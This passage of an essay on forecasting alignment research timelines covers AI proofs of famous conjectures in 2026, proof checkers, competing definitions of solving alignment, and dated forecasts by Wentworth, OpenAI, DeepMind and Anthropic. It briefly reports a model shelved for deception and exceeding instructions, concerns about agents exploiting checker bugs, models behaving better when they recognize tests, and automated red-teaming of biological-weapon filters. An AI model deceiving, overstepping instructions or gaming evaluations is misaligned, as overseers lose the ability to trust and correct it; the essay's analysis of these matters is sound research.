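| AI Impacts' half-life, expected number | 4 | 6 | 12 |

Sempere planned to check after three, five and ten years, and to become more skeptical of the rule if the count fell outside the 99% interval. The first three years ended around the start of 2026, but as of early December 2026 he doesn't seem to have published a count, so it's unclear whether it fell within the interval. The count would still be worth making if it stopped at the three-year mark, because human mathematicians did most of the work in those years and much less of it the following year.

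The five-year count, due around the end of 2027, will instead test Sempere's assumption that conjectures are resolved independently of one another. His simulation produces narrow intervals because of that assumption. A new method that works on many conjectures at once would break it, and such a method appeared in 2026.

### What AI did to the waiting times

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow (reported in the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). On October 6 it released hundreds more results. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 problems in that release, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave its model. OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By October 10 it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues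 consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, in 1859 (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it by working with the company's AI model, Claude.

Laplace's rule gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.6% chance of being resolved in 2026, and Hisano and Sornette's rate gave it 1%. Its resolution alone is not strong evidence against these rates, because at 1% a year, about one of a hundred famous problems should be resolved each year. The October release is much harder to reconcile with the old rates, because it includes 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI models. At 1% a year, five of the 500 would be resolved in a year, and resolving 90 would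 take about 20 years.

One possible explanation was that AI systems were solving the famous problems that happened to suit them. Most of their successes in August 2026 were on questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) examined how those questions differ from the rest of mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence because people had named it beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that it was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign, and that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

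The forecasters overestimated how long the problem would take, which is the opposite of the planning fallacy. They weren't planning their own work, and one surprise doesn't show that forecasters in general are too pessimistic, but a planner who had lengthened their estimate to allow for the usual overruns would have made it less accurate.

The old resolution rates went wrong mainly because they measure effort in calendar years, which works while a conjecture gets about the same amount of work each year. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the October release used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so a company can now make thousands of serious attempts in a few months.

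Laplace's rule can take this into account if a trial is a unit of effort instead of a year. Suppose people have worked on a conjecture for 50 years, and in the 51st year, AI systems put in as much effort as people did in the previous 50. The chance of resolving the conjecture that year is 1 in 52 (about 2%) if trials are years, and 50 in 101 (about 50%) if trials are units of effort. But nobody has a record of how much work people put into any conjecture, or a good way to convert that work into hours of computing.

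OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about 3,600 of its 4,000 problems. Another pass by the same model would probably add much less than the first, because it has already made progress on the problems within its reach. Solutions may therefore come in bursts when stronger models appear, and a single yearly rate would not describe that pattern well.

People's work still mattered, too. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of the first reactions, summarizes *Quanta*'s contrast between Alpöge, who guided Claude through months of repeated work, and OpenAI, which got most of its October results from a single prompt.

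### What a proof checker adds

Alpöge published his proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to Torres's digest, he said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A referee reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to read that many.

Mathematicians checked the Lean code for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies the proof on four grounds: the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.

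A checker speeds up research because a model can fail a thousand times on a problem without anyone having to read the failures. Without a checker, people must read every attempt that looks plausible, and their reading time becomes the limit. A checker can also grade a model's answers during training. Yudkowsky expects the methods to generalize to "anything you can definitely test", which is a large category but excludes a good deal of research.

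It is reasonable to doubt that the speed of 2026 will carry over to fields without a checker. That doubt doesn't apply to the older waiting times, because most of the 60 resolved conjectures in Hisano and Sornette's data date from before proof checkers, when mathematicians read one another's proofs and argued about them. Those mathematicians did have an agreed standard of proof, which many fields lack.

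Passing a checker also doesn't guarantee that the original problem has been solved. Only 42% of the problems in the October release came with a complete Lean certificate, and by October 10 nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, so a correct proof of a slightly different statement would pass. Checkers can also have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that researchers found several in Lean's core and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, hasn't seen an agent do this unasked, but he built a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Few other fields have a test nearly as strict as Lean, and a model that can find bugs in Lean will probably find weak points in a benchmark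 more easily.

Bergal suggests using the conjecture data for open theoretical problems in AI to the extent that those resemble mathematical ones. Some alignment questions do, such as whether a given training rule must lead to a given behavior under stated assumptions. For these, the 1% rate is now much too slow, and 2026 is the better guide. But whether a system more capable than people will keep to its developers' intentions in an untested situation is a question nobody has managed to state in a form that a computer could check. The human record is the closer comparison there, and its 1% rate gives only a 10% chance of an answer within ten years. Even this comparison is rough, because the people behind that record agreed on what would count as an answer.

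## Deciding when a research problem is solved

Mathematicians could say when a conjecture was resolved because they had agreed beforehand on what would resolve it. To measure an overrun in other research, people also need to agree on a completion criterion before the work starts, and most fields don't have one.

A deliverable is what a team hands over, such as a tunnel, a software package or a method for training AI systems. The completion criterion is the test of whether it counts as finished. The distinction hardly matters for a tunnel, which is finished if trains run through it, but it matters in research, where a group can release a training method on the promised day, with code and a paper, before anyone knows whether the method works as intended.

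Engineering records measure overruns on deliverables. If a city builds a road to relieve congestion, the overrun stops growing the day the road opens, even if traffic is as bad as before. An overrun ratio of 1.2 on the road therefore doesn't show whether congestion improved.

### Problems with no stopping rule

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) distinguished "tame" problems from "wicked" ones. Someone solving an equation or looking for checkmate in five moves has a tame problem and will know when it is solved. Wicked problems include where to put a freeway, how to reduce crime and how to change a school curriculum. Among other traits, they have no stopping rule. Planners stop working on crime because they run out of time, money or patience, not because the problem is solved.

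By this standard, Kahneman's curriculum team was working on a wicked problem, yet the project has an overrun ratio because the team had chosen a textbook as its deliverable and stopped when the textbook was written. The ratio doesn't measure whether the textbook improved anyone's education, and the schools rarely used it.

Alignment has several of the features on Rittel and Webber's list. People don't agree on how to formulate it. It has no obvious stopping rule, because each new generation of models can fail in new ways. It also has no final test, because the effects of an AI system continue long after its developers have finished checking it.

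Other features fit only partly. Rittel and Webber say that every attempt at a wicked problem counts, since nobody can build a freeway to see how it works and then easily undo it. Developers routinely retrain today's models after a failure, but they couldn't retrain a system that had escaped their control. Rittel and Webber also hold that every wicked problem is essentially unique, and they warn planners against copying San Francisco's subway in another city. That may be good advice about design, but Flyvbjerg's rail data are still useful for budgeting the new subway, because a project that needs a unique solution can still have an ordinary overrun.

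Herbert Simon thought the line between well-structured and ill-structured problems was blurred. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), he lists six marks of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, together with a mechanical way to apply it. Proving a theorem has this mark if a proof checker is available, but designing a house doesn't unless the architect uses a standard design. Simon argues that nearly all real problems start out ill-structured and become well-structured only when somebody prepares them for solving.

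If Simon is right, researchers can give a problem a stopping rule, but they risk solving a substitute for the problem. His example is chess, where the best move is well defined in principle but impractical to compute. A chess program therefore looks for the move with the highest score on an approximate formula, and it can find that move and still lose the game. A set of alignment tests is a similar approximation. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the whole alignment problem as a gap between what people really want and the stand-in that a model learns from. A sound proof checker closes that gap for a precisely stated theorem. In many other fields, finding an equally faithful criterion is a large part of the difficulty.

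### One forecast, three verdicts

Suppose a research group forecasts that in three years it will have a working method for keeping AI systems honest, but doesn't write down what "working" means.

After two years, the method passes its first tests on the model the group used to develop it. After five years, other researchers show that it also works on the next generation of models. Nobody ever shows that it works on systems more capable than the people evaluating them. The table gives the overrun ratio for each definition of "working" and shows how that ratio would change the group's next three-year forecast.

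| What "working" means | Year reached | Overrun ratio | Next three-year forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes its first tests | 2 | 0.67 | 2 years |
| Holds on the next generation of models | 5 | 1.67 | 5 years |
| Holds for systems more capable than their evaluators | Never | None | Unknown |

So the same forecast was a year too long, two years too short, or impossible to correct. A critic and a supporter of the group could each pick the row that suits them without misreporting anything.

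Averaging the rows wouldn't help, because each measures something different. Treating the last row as a censored case would help only if the group had intended to meet that row's criterion from the start. In that case, if observation ended after ten years, the ratio would be at least 3.3. Otherwise, the figure would only show that the group didn't meet a criterion it had never promised to meet.

### What people mean by solving alignment

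The ambiguity in this example also exists in the literature. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, sets out one of the more careful definitions. He is concerned with superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is vastly better than any human expert at basically any cognitive task. For him, people have solved the problem when they have met four conditions:

- **Safety:** they have avoided a loss of control, in which AI systems gain power that nobody intended them to have and end up dominant, with humans sidelined or dead.
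- **Benefits:** they have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, whether or not they choose to use them.
- **Creation:** they have built superintelligent AI agents.
- **Elicitation:** they can safely get those agents to do the main useful things the agents are capable of.

Carlsmith says that people have *avoided* the problem if they never build such agents, and *handled* it if they build them but can use them safely only for limited tasks or under tight restrictions. He deliberately leaves out stricter standards, so solving the problem in his sense doesn't mean that people can safely build still more powerful systems, keep up with reckless competitors, or stay safe permanently. They might not even be safe for the next few decades, since somebody else's AI might already be out of control.

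Under this definition, nobody can solve alignment before somebody builds a superintelligence, because Creation is one of the conditions. If a group found the right method in 2030 and nobody built such a system until 2040, the problem would be solved in 2040 at the earliest. The overrun would partly measure how slowly other people had made AI more capable. MIRI wants all AI development to stop until the alignment problem is solved. It can't be using this definition, because the pause could then never end. It presumably means that people must know that a method will work before anyone builds a superintelligence.

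Carlsmith has also reworded his first condition. In an earlier draft, *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, it was to avoid "a bad form of AI takeover". He now prefers "loss of control", because "takeover" suggests a single coordinated effort, whereas many AI systems might go wrong separately, for different reasons.

Jan Leike's plan is to build an AI that people can trust to do alignment research for them, which sets a much earlier endpoint. He already had this plan at OpenAI, as he explained in the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The AI's trustworthiness is harder to test than its skill, which is fairly easy to test. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 have passed his team's interview on research brainstorming. A forecast that ends at this point covers only the time until people hand the problem over, which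 may be a small part of the time until anyone solves it.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "alignment". Under task reliability, an AI is aligned if it does what its developers and users want. Under social judiciousness, it is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Under takeover avoidance, it is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world, which a capable system might hide.

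Progress under one of these definitions can be a setback under another. Someone working on reliability will want a model to make fewer false statements. Someone worried about takeover may object that the same work makes the model more competent, and so better at deceiving its overseers if it has bad aims. The definitions also differ in whether the research could ever be finished. Jha and colleagues count a system as misaligned in the reliability sense if its outputs fall short of the best possible in any respect, so their definition, read literally, makes reliability research endless.

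Gerrit Großmann (2026), of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that a system can't be aligned with human values once and for all, because those values vary between people, change over time and may change because of AI itself. He also cites proofs that no general procedure can check whether an arbitrary, sufficiently complex system will behave as specified.

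Großmann gives an example of how a verdict can change long afterward. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. By the standards of the time, the system would have been aligned. If Transformers later did severe harm, someone judging by consequences could call the same system misaligned. He proposes judging a system against targets set in advance, as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known when they acted.

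His remedy is sound, and forecasters could adopt it for completion criteria. His argument against any finish line is weaker, because the proofs are about the worst case and he accepts that people can sometimes meet narrow, well-specified targets. Changing values also matter less to Carlsmith's safety condition than to the others, because it concerns flagrant cases that nearly everyone involved would recognize as disasters. Forecasters' difficulty is having several possible criteria and no agreement on which to use.

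### One model and the whole field

A company deciding whether to release a model needs a criterion only for that model. OpenAI applied one when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed on September 28, 2026, ahead of a planned October release, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked without checking back for directions. Gangwar (2026) adds in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement in handling tasks without human help. Exceeding instructions also does the most damage in that kind of work.

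This criterion was tested on a known date and was not met, which hurt the company that set it. Few statements about solving alignment could be tested that way. But OpenAI both built the model and set the criterion, and a company can relax a criterion it sets for itself.

A pass would also have been harder to interpret than this failure, because models can behave better when they recognize a test. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. In a more reassuring case, Leike reports that his colleagues found training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested. After they removed it, the model was less aware and less misaligned. He concludes that this awareness has had only a minor effect on the measured progress, at least for Anthropic's models.

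OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it confirmed the GPT-6.1 Astra decision. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, and builders of aircraft and nuclear plants already use them. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complications that make it hard to match the rigor of aviation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets different safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

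A safety case covers one system in one setting. A regulator who certifies an airliner doesn't declare aviation safety solved, and the manufacturer has to make a new argument for the next design. Likewise, an AI developer could finish dozens of safety cases without solving AI safety. This is why Evan Hubinger's position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is consistent. He thinks so well of one model, Claude 3 Opus, that he would find it hard to choose between the values it would reach on full reflection and those of an average person, but he still thinks the alignment problem is open.

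A forecaster can estimate how long the next safety case will take, compare the estimate with the actual time, and build up a record. Solving alignment as a whole would require an argument that covers systems nobody has built yet, and the forecaster can't use a record of finished safety cases to predict when researchers will have one.

### Changes of scope in engineering

One fair objection is that engineering projects change too, as the Sydney Opera House did, so research differs only in degree. Flyvbjerg and his critics Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui disagree about which baseline to use and how far scope changes explain overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also point out that the real decision to build often comes long before the formal one, and that overruns measured from the real decision are typically much larger.

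Both sides, though, measure to the same end point. They take the actual cost from the accounts when the project is complete, and disagree about which estimate to divide it by. In the invented example, everyone agrees on the estimate of three years but disagrees about whether the actual duration is two years, five years or unknown.

Scope changes in engineering also tend to leave a record. A client who wants an extra station has to approve it and pay for it, so an analyst can find the change later and decide how to treat it. A research group that sets out to make superhuman systems safe can end up with a set of tests for chatbots without anyone having to approve the change, so there may be no record of it.

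The objection is stronger for software, where a team can finish on time by dropping the features it couldn't build. IT overrun figures probably don't reflect many of these dropped features. Research groups could also make the objection true by writing down at the start what would count as a solution and dating every change to that criterion. Their work would then differ from engineering only in degree, and an analyst could calculate an overrun ratio for each version of the goal. Few groups have much reason to do this unless a funder asks.

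### Milestones

The other objection is that researchers can divide the problem into milestones, each with a clear test, and forecast those instead of the whole. Simon's architect works in roughly this way, turning the vague task of designing a house into smaller ones such as planning the heating.

Some alignment research already works this way. Leike lists several areas where the field can measure progress. One is automated auditing, in which one AI model tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. For some others, he uses a score called performance gap recovered. Suppose a weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right, and a strong model trained on correct answers gets 90%. If the strong model gets 80% when it learns only from the weak supervisor, it has recovered two thirds of the gap. A group could forecast when it will recover 90% of the gap, and anyone could check the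 forecast.

Meeting every milestone amounts to solving the problem only if somebody has shown that the milestones are sufficient. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, so when Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor proved enough of that conjecture in 1994, they also proved Fermat's theorem. NASA's engineers could likewise calculate that a crew with a large enough rocket, a lander and a way to dock would reach the Moon and return.

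Alignment researchers have nothing comparable. For example, they can calculate the recovered-gap score only where they know the correct answers. They couldn't calculate the 90% in the example for a system more capable than its evaluators, on questions the evaluators can't answer. Parts that pass separately may also fail when combined. Großmann cites a 2026 study in which organizations made of many AI agents achieved their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned.

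Some milestones would make a problem easier to solve but aren't meant to be parts of the solution. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith discusses intermediate goals of this kind, such as a global pause in AI development, automated alignment researchers and more transparent AI systems. People could reach all of them and still not know how to align a superintelligence.

A safety case tries to supply the missing link by arguing from particular test results to a conclusion about risk. If developers could write one as rigorous as those in aviation, a list of milestones would be much more useful to a planner. Until then, milestone forecasts are useful for managing a research group and provide a record of how well it estimates its own work. Adding up the forecast durations gives the time to finish the list, which is at best a minimum for the time to solve the problem.

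### Forecasts too vague to score

Loosely stated goals have caused the same trouble in forecasting. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them, and the first reason he gives is that forecasters often stated them too imprecisely to judge.

Some of the old forecasts were clear enough to check, such as one from 1980 that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. Others were too vague. In 1964 forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Another 1964 forecast was that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that the growth of the internet could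 make this true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

Even a forecast of a precisely defined event can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000, but the two sources researchers found for checking it disagreed substantially, and one counted only people 15 and older. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so even a clear miss is hard to interpret. Muehlhauser complains that nobody can tell whether long-range forecasts are usually wrong.

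"Alignment will be solved by 2035" is closer to the weather forecast than to the population forecast. Muehlhauser notes that human judges could decide later whether such a statement came true, but he warns that this can be prohibitively expensive. For alignment, the answer could also depend on who the judges are. Leike might consider the human part of the work finished once there is a trustworthy automated researcher, while a judge using Carlsmith's definition would still be waiting for a superintelligence. A forecaster who appoints judges therefore also has to tell them which definition to use.

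## Dated forecasts in alignment research and their outcomes

Alignment researchers seldom say publicly when they expect to finish, and those who do rarely define what would count as finishing. But since 2021 a few have given dates for their work, and some of those dates have passed.

### Five years of one researcher's plan

The fullest record comes from John Wentworth, an independent researcher who reviews his own progress near the end of each year. In *The Plan*, the first post in the series, from late 2021, he proposed clearing up basic confusions about what agents are and then building an AI that correctly learns human values and pursues them. He gave this a better than even chance of working before an advanced AI killed everyone. His median for the arrival of such AI was 10 to 15 years, which he called a gut estimate.

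Wentworth forecast that alignment would be solved before dangerous AI arrived, but he gave no date for solving it. If alignment takes 12 years and dangerous AI takes 13, he was right. If dangerous AI takes five years, his plan fails even though the research never ran late. A year after the forecast, though, he described himself as having been optimistic about solving alignment in 10 to 15 years. On that reading, the research is due between 2031 and 2036.

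At the same time, Wentworth disclosed a private estimate of eight years, with about three for the core concepts and five for making the theory work in practice, with some overlap. He said the better than even odds already allowed for the planning fallacy and unpleasant surprises. Stretching eight years to between 10 and 15 is an uplift of 25% to 88%. Engineering records would suggest a similar uplift, but Wentworth didn't mention any. Kokotajlo would call this bias correction and ask where the number came from.

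Wentworth was more explicit about a smaller task. If dangerous AI suddenly looked close, he would stop doing theory and build the best system he could from whatever people understood by then. He expected this to take less than 12 months but planned for 18 to 24 because of the planning fallacy, safety margins and the need to iterate. The 58% uplift for IT schedules would turn 12 months into 19, which is within his range. The IT record also covers this kind of work, building something from known parts. Nobody knows whether his correction was large enough, because he hasn't yet had to do the task.

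For the open-ended part he had much less to go on. He expected the field to go within about five years from not knowing which questions to ask to having a general roadmap and a set of tools. At the least, he expected to have a workable paradigm himself, whether or not others adopted it. He called this a crucial part of his reasoning, and said that he based the five years on eyeballing the rate of progress and on a gut feeling about how close the ideas were. The five years end in December 2026.

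In the first review, at the end of 2022, Wentworth thought he was on course for the eight-year estimate or slightly ahead of it, and that the shape of a paradigm was becoming visible. He gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the field would mainly be working on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

But he had missed the one near-term date in the original post. He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting natural abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. Natural abstractions are the concepts that many different minds would arrive at if they learned from the same environment. The temperature of a gas is a standard example, since it sums up nearly everything useful about the motion of the molecules. An attempt on the Game of Life, a simple simulated world on a grid, basically didn't work, though a narrower version worked on a small image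 network. The post had allowed about seven months, and after twelve he still didn't have the algorithms, so the overrun ratio was at least 1.7.

That ratio measures calendar time, and Wentworth hadn't spent all of it on the algorithms. He had accepted nearly every invitation to a conference or workshop in early 2022, which he regretted, and had spent months training other people. These distractions matter for planning, because the next year will have its own, but not for judging how hard the problem is.

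By the end of 2022, Wentworth no longer treated learning human values as the main target for early advanced AI. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, the second step is to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good goal and then redirect the AI's search process toward it. An overrun ratio for the whole plan would therefore divide the time taken by one project by the estimate for another.

In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell spent three to four months trying to turn the theory into an image editor that could, for example, move one person's head. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned little from it. At the end of 2024, Wentworth wrote that he had largely given up hope that the field would soon have a paradigm, and that his probability of a good outcome was now below 50%. He and Lorell estimated that they needed to be three to four times as productive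 to feel that they were basically on track.

That remark implies a much longer forecast than the original one. Two years earlier, he had estimated seven more years. If they had about ten years left, the longer of his two scenarios, the work would need 30 to 40 years at its existing speed.

Little of the change in Wentworth's forecast came from slow steps. He considered the theoretical results far better than he would have expected in 2020 from two people, and he told a reader that getting the theory to work in practice had been about as hard as he expected. But he no longer counted on the rest of the field, so the two of them would have to do more of the work. Correcting his forecast by comparing how long past steps took with his estimates would have missed most of this change.

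*The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) describes the search for the "next foothold" as wide open and very exploratory. Wentworth doesn't seem to have published a review for 2026 yet. The field-wide forecast has failed by his own account. Opinions differ on whether he has a workable paradigm of his own. He thinks his main result, a mathematical condition for when a concept is natural, could be called the only rigorous foothold anyone has on the core problem. A reader who commented on the 2025 update thought the theory too simple and probably useless.

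Wentworth had a similar case to consult at the outset, MIRI's theoretical work. In *The Plan*, an imagined skeptic notes how slowly that work had gone and asks why his should go much faster. Wentworth answers that MIRI had mostly asked not quite the right questions in not quite the right ways, because it wanted to design one kind of AI instead of understanding agents in general. He argues that the general theory should be easier to find because bacteria, markets and neural networks all provide data on it. He may be right, but planners who set aside a slow predecessor nearly always have a reason, and Flyvbjerg's study of uniqueness bias suggests that the reason is often weaker than they think.

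### Programs that stopped

In 2017, MIRI began a program to find new foundations for building AI that people could align, without relying on the methods used to train today's neural networks. In December 2019, its researchers saw steady progress but found the concrete results disappointing. A year later, Nate Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had largely failed, in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

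Soares didn't know whether the problem was how the team had done the work, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. In terms of the two-parameter model, he couldn't tell a low λ from an approach that would never work, even after three years on the project. Some of his colleagues still hoped to rescue it.

MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reports less concrete progress than the organization had expected, but neither the newsletter nor MIRI's strategy update gives a date by which it had expected more. The update does include a numerical forecast for spending. A year earlier, MIRI had predicted a 2020 budget of $6.8 million, and it now expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million, largely because of the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. MIRI could therefore report a budget overrun of about 9%, but it had no dated forecast from which to calculate a research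 overrun. Outsiders couldn't estimate one either, because MIRI kept most of the work private.

According to a footnote in MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky had come to think that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their current level of cognitive ability and should work on enhancing human cognition first. This was a change of plan, so a forecaster can't describe it as a delay.

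In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence in four years. The first step was to build an automated alignment researcher, which Leike still wants to do. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gives a completion criterion in a footnote. The solution has to include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community that the problem is solved. This criterion is better than most because outsiders judge whether it has been met, but OpenAI didn't say how many of them it would have to convince.

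The company called the goal incredibly ambitious and said that it might not succeed, so four years was a target, and the people who set it may have expected to miss it. Wentworth instead made a forecast with odds. Someone who misses a target that they had a 20% chance of meeting hasn't misjudged anything, so mixing targets with forecasts will make researchers look more optimistic than they are.

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after about ten and a half months, or 22% of the planned four years. It had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never got anything close to that, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI didn't respond to his request for comment.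 According to one source, nobody had told the team how to count the 20%, which could have meant 20% each year for four years or only 5% each year. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the source said a lack of computing power held back its bigger ideas.

If the shortage of chips ended the project, it is a censored case with an overrun ratio of at least 0.22, which rules out almost nothing. But there may have been other causes. Both of the project's leaders had resigned that week, and Kahn reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran the company, then described an approach that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work to make future models safe. They may have doubted the research as well as declining to fund it.

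Others, including Leike at Anthropic, could still reach the goal by July 2027. But by his account the problem was still unsolved in January 2026, and meeting OpenAI's criterion would also require convincing many of his colleagues.

Google DeepMind's case differs from the other two because its researchers ran a test and acted on the result. Google DeepMind reported in April 2024 that its mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, had two main goals: scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept people can understand. The team gave no date for either goal.

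Within a year it had lowered the priority of this work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to serve ambitious purposes, they should already make something possible that simpler tools didn't. They tested this on detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised with tricks that weren't in the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled examples, did this almost perfectly. A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit its training data. One using about 20 features could, but did clearly worse than the probe on the new tricks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

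The DeepMind team still found sparse autoencoders helpful for spotting flaws in data sets. Later results have been mostly discouraging. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test with known true features, and the autoencoders recovered 9% of them. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, reports that the team has since given up its goal of fully reverse-engineering models in favor of work that it can check on today's models.

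The team made no forecast, so this should not be counted as a failed one. The team dropped a method but kept its broader aim of understanding models well enough to make them safe. A funder who penalized the change would be rewarding teams that never test whether their methods are useful.

### Targets at Anthropic

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company the goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027 (Gülen, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, 2025). He also hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years (quoted in AI Frontiers, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, 2025).

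The 2027 target is hard to score, even apart from the words "reliably" and "most", because "by 2027" could mean before the year starts, which gave Anthropic 20 months, or before it ends, which gave it 32. If the company meets the target in mid-2029, the overrun ratio will be about 2.5 on the first reading and 1.6 on the second. Some people in the field doubt that it will meet the target at all. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* is a rebuttal by someone who was once more hopeful about interpretability.

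Anthropic has also published goals that are easier to check. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gives each goal a target date, and an archive, *Previous goals*, records the outcomes of those the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal was world-class internal red-teaming, which means attacking one's own safeguards to find weak points. Anthropic set it on February 19, 2026, with a target of January 1, 2027, and completed it on October 6. The work was planned to take 316 days and took 229, an overrun ratio of 0.72.

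The test was whether Anthropic's own attacks would turn up more substantial findings than its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to get past its safeguards. Anthropic built an automated attacker and ran it on the same eight questions and three generations of biological weapons filters that the outsiders had faced between April and September. It beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one to two days, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

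This is the only one of these forecasts that was met, and its criterion was good because it compared the system with people doing the same job. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and the goal concerned safeguards against misuse of a model, not alignment. An alignment goal on the same roadmap, to uphold the document that describes the character and principles Anthropic wants Claude to have, had a target date of October 1, 2026. It isn't clear whether the company has met it.

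### What the collection supports

The table lists the forecasts that had a date or could be given one. It leaves out the goal due on October 1, 2026, and the work at MIRI and DeepMind, which had no dates.

| Forecaster and aim | Made | Due | Test of success | State in December 2026 | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth: algorithms that extract abstractions | Late 2021 | Mid-2022 | Ready to demonstrate | Not ready after a year | At least 1.7 |
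| Wentworth: a workable paradigm | Late 2021 | Late 2026 | A general roadmap and tools | Hope for the field mostly gone by 2024 | At least 1 |
| Wentworth: the whole plan | Late 2021 | 2029, or 2031 to 2036 | Works before dangerous AI arrives | Running, with a changed aim | None yet |
| OpenAI: core challenges of superintelligence alignment | July 2023 | July 2027 | Convinces the research community | Team disbanded in 2024 | At least 0.22 |
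| Amodei: detecting most model problems | April 2025 | Start or end of 2027 | Not defined | Pending | None yet |
| Anthropic: automated red-teaming | February 2026 | January 2027 | Beats the bug bounties | Finished in October 2026 | 0.72 |

Only the last row has an exact ratio, because only that work is finished. If these cases were compiled as engineers compile theirs, with completed projects only, the database would have one entry and an average overrun ratio of 0.72. A planner using it would shorten a three-year estimate to about two years and two months. This mistake is easy to avoid with all six rows in view, but harder to notice in the larger databases.

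The direction of the error looks better supported, since both alignment forecasts that have come due were missed, but two misses are weak evidence. If the forecasts were independent and each had an even chance of coming true, both would fail a quarter of the time. A double miss was more likely than that because both forecasts came from one person and depended on the same theory. The case for expecting researchers to underestimate still depends mainly on psychologists' studies of thesis writers and other people.

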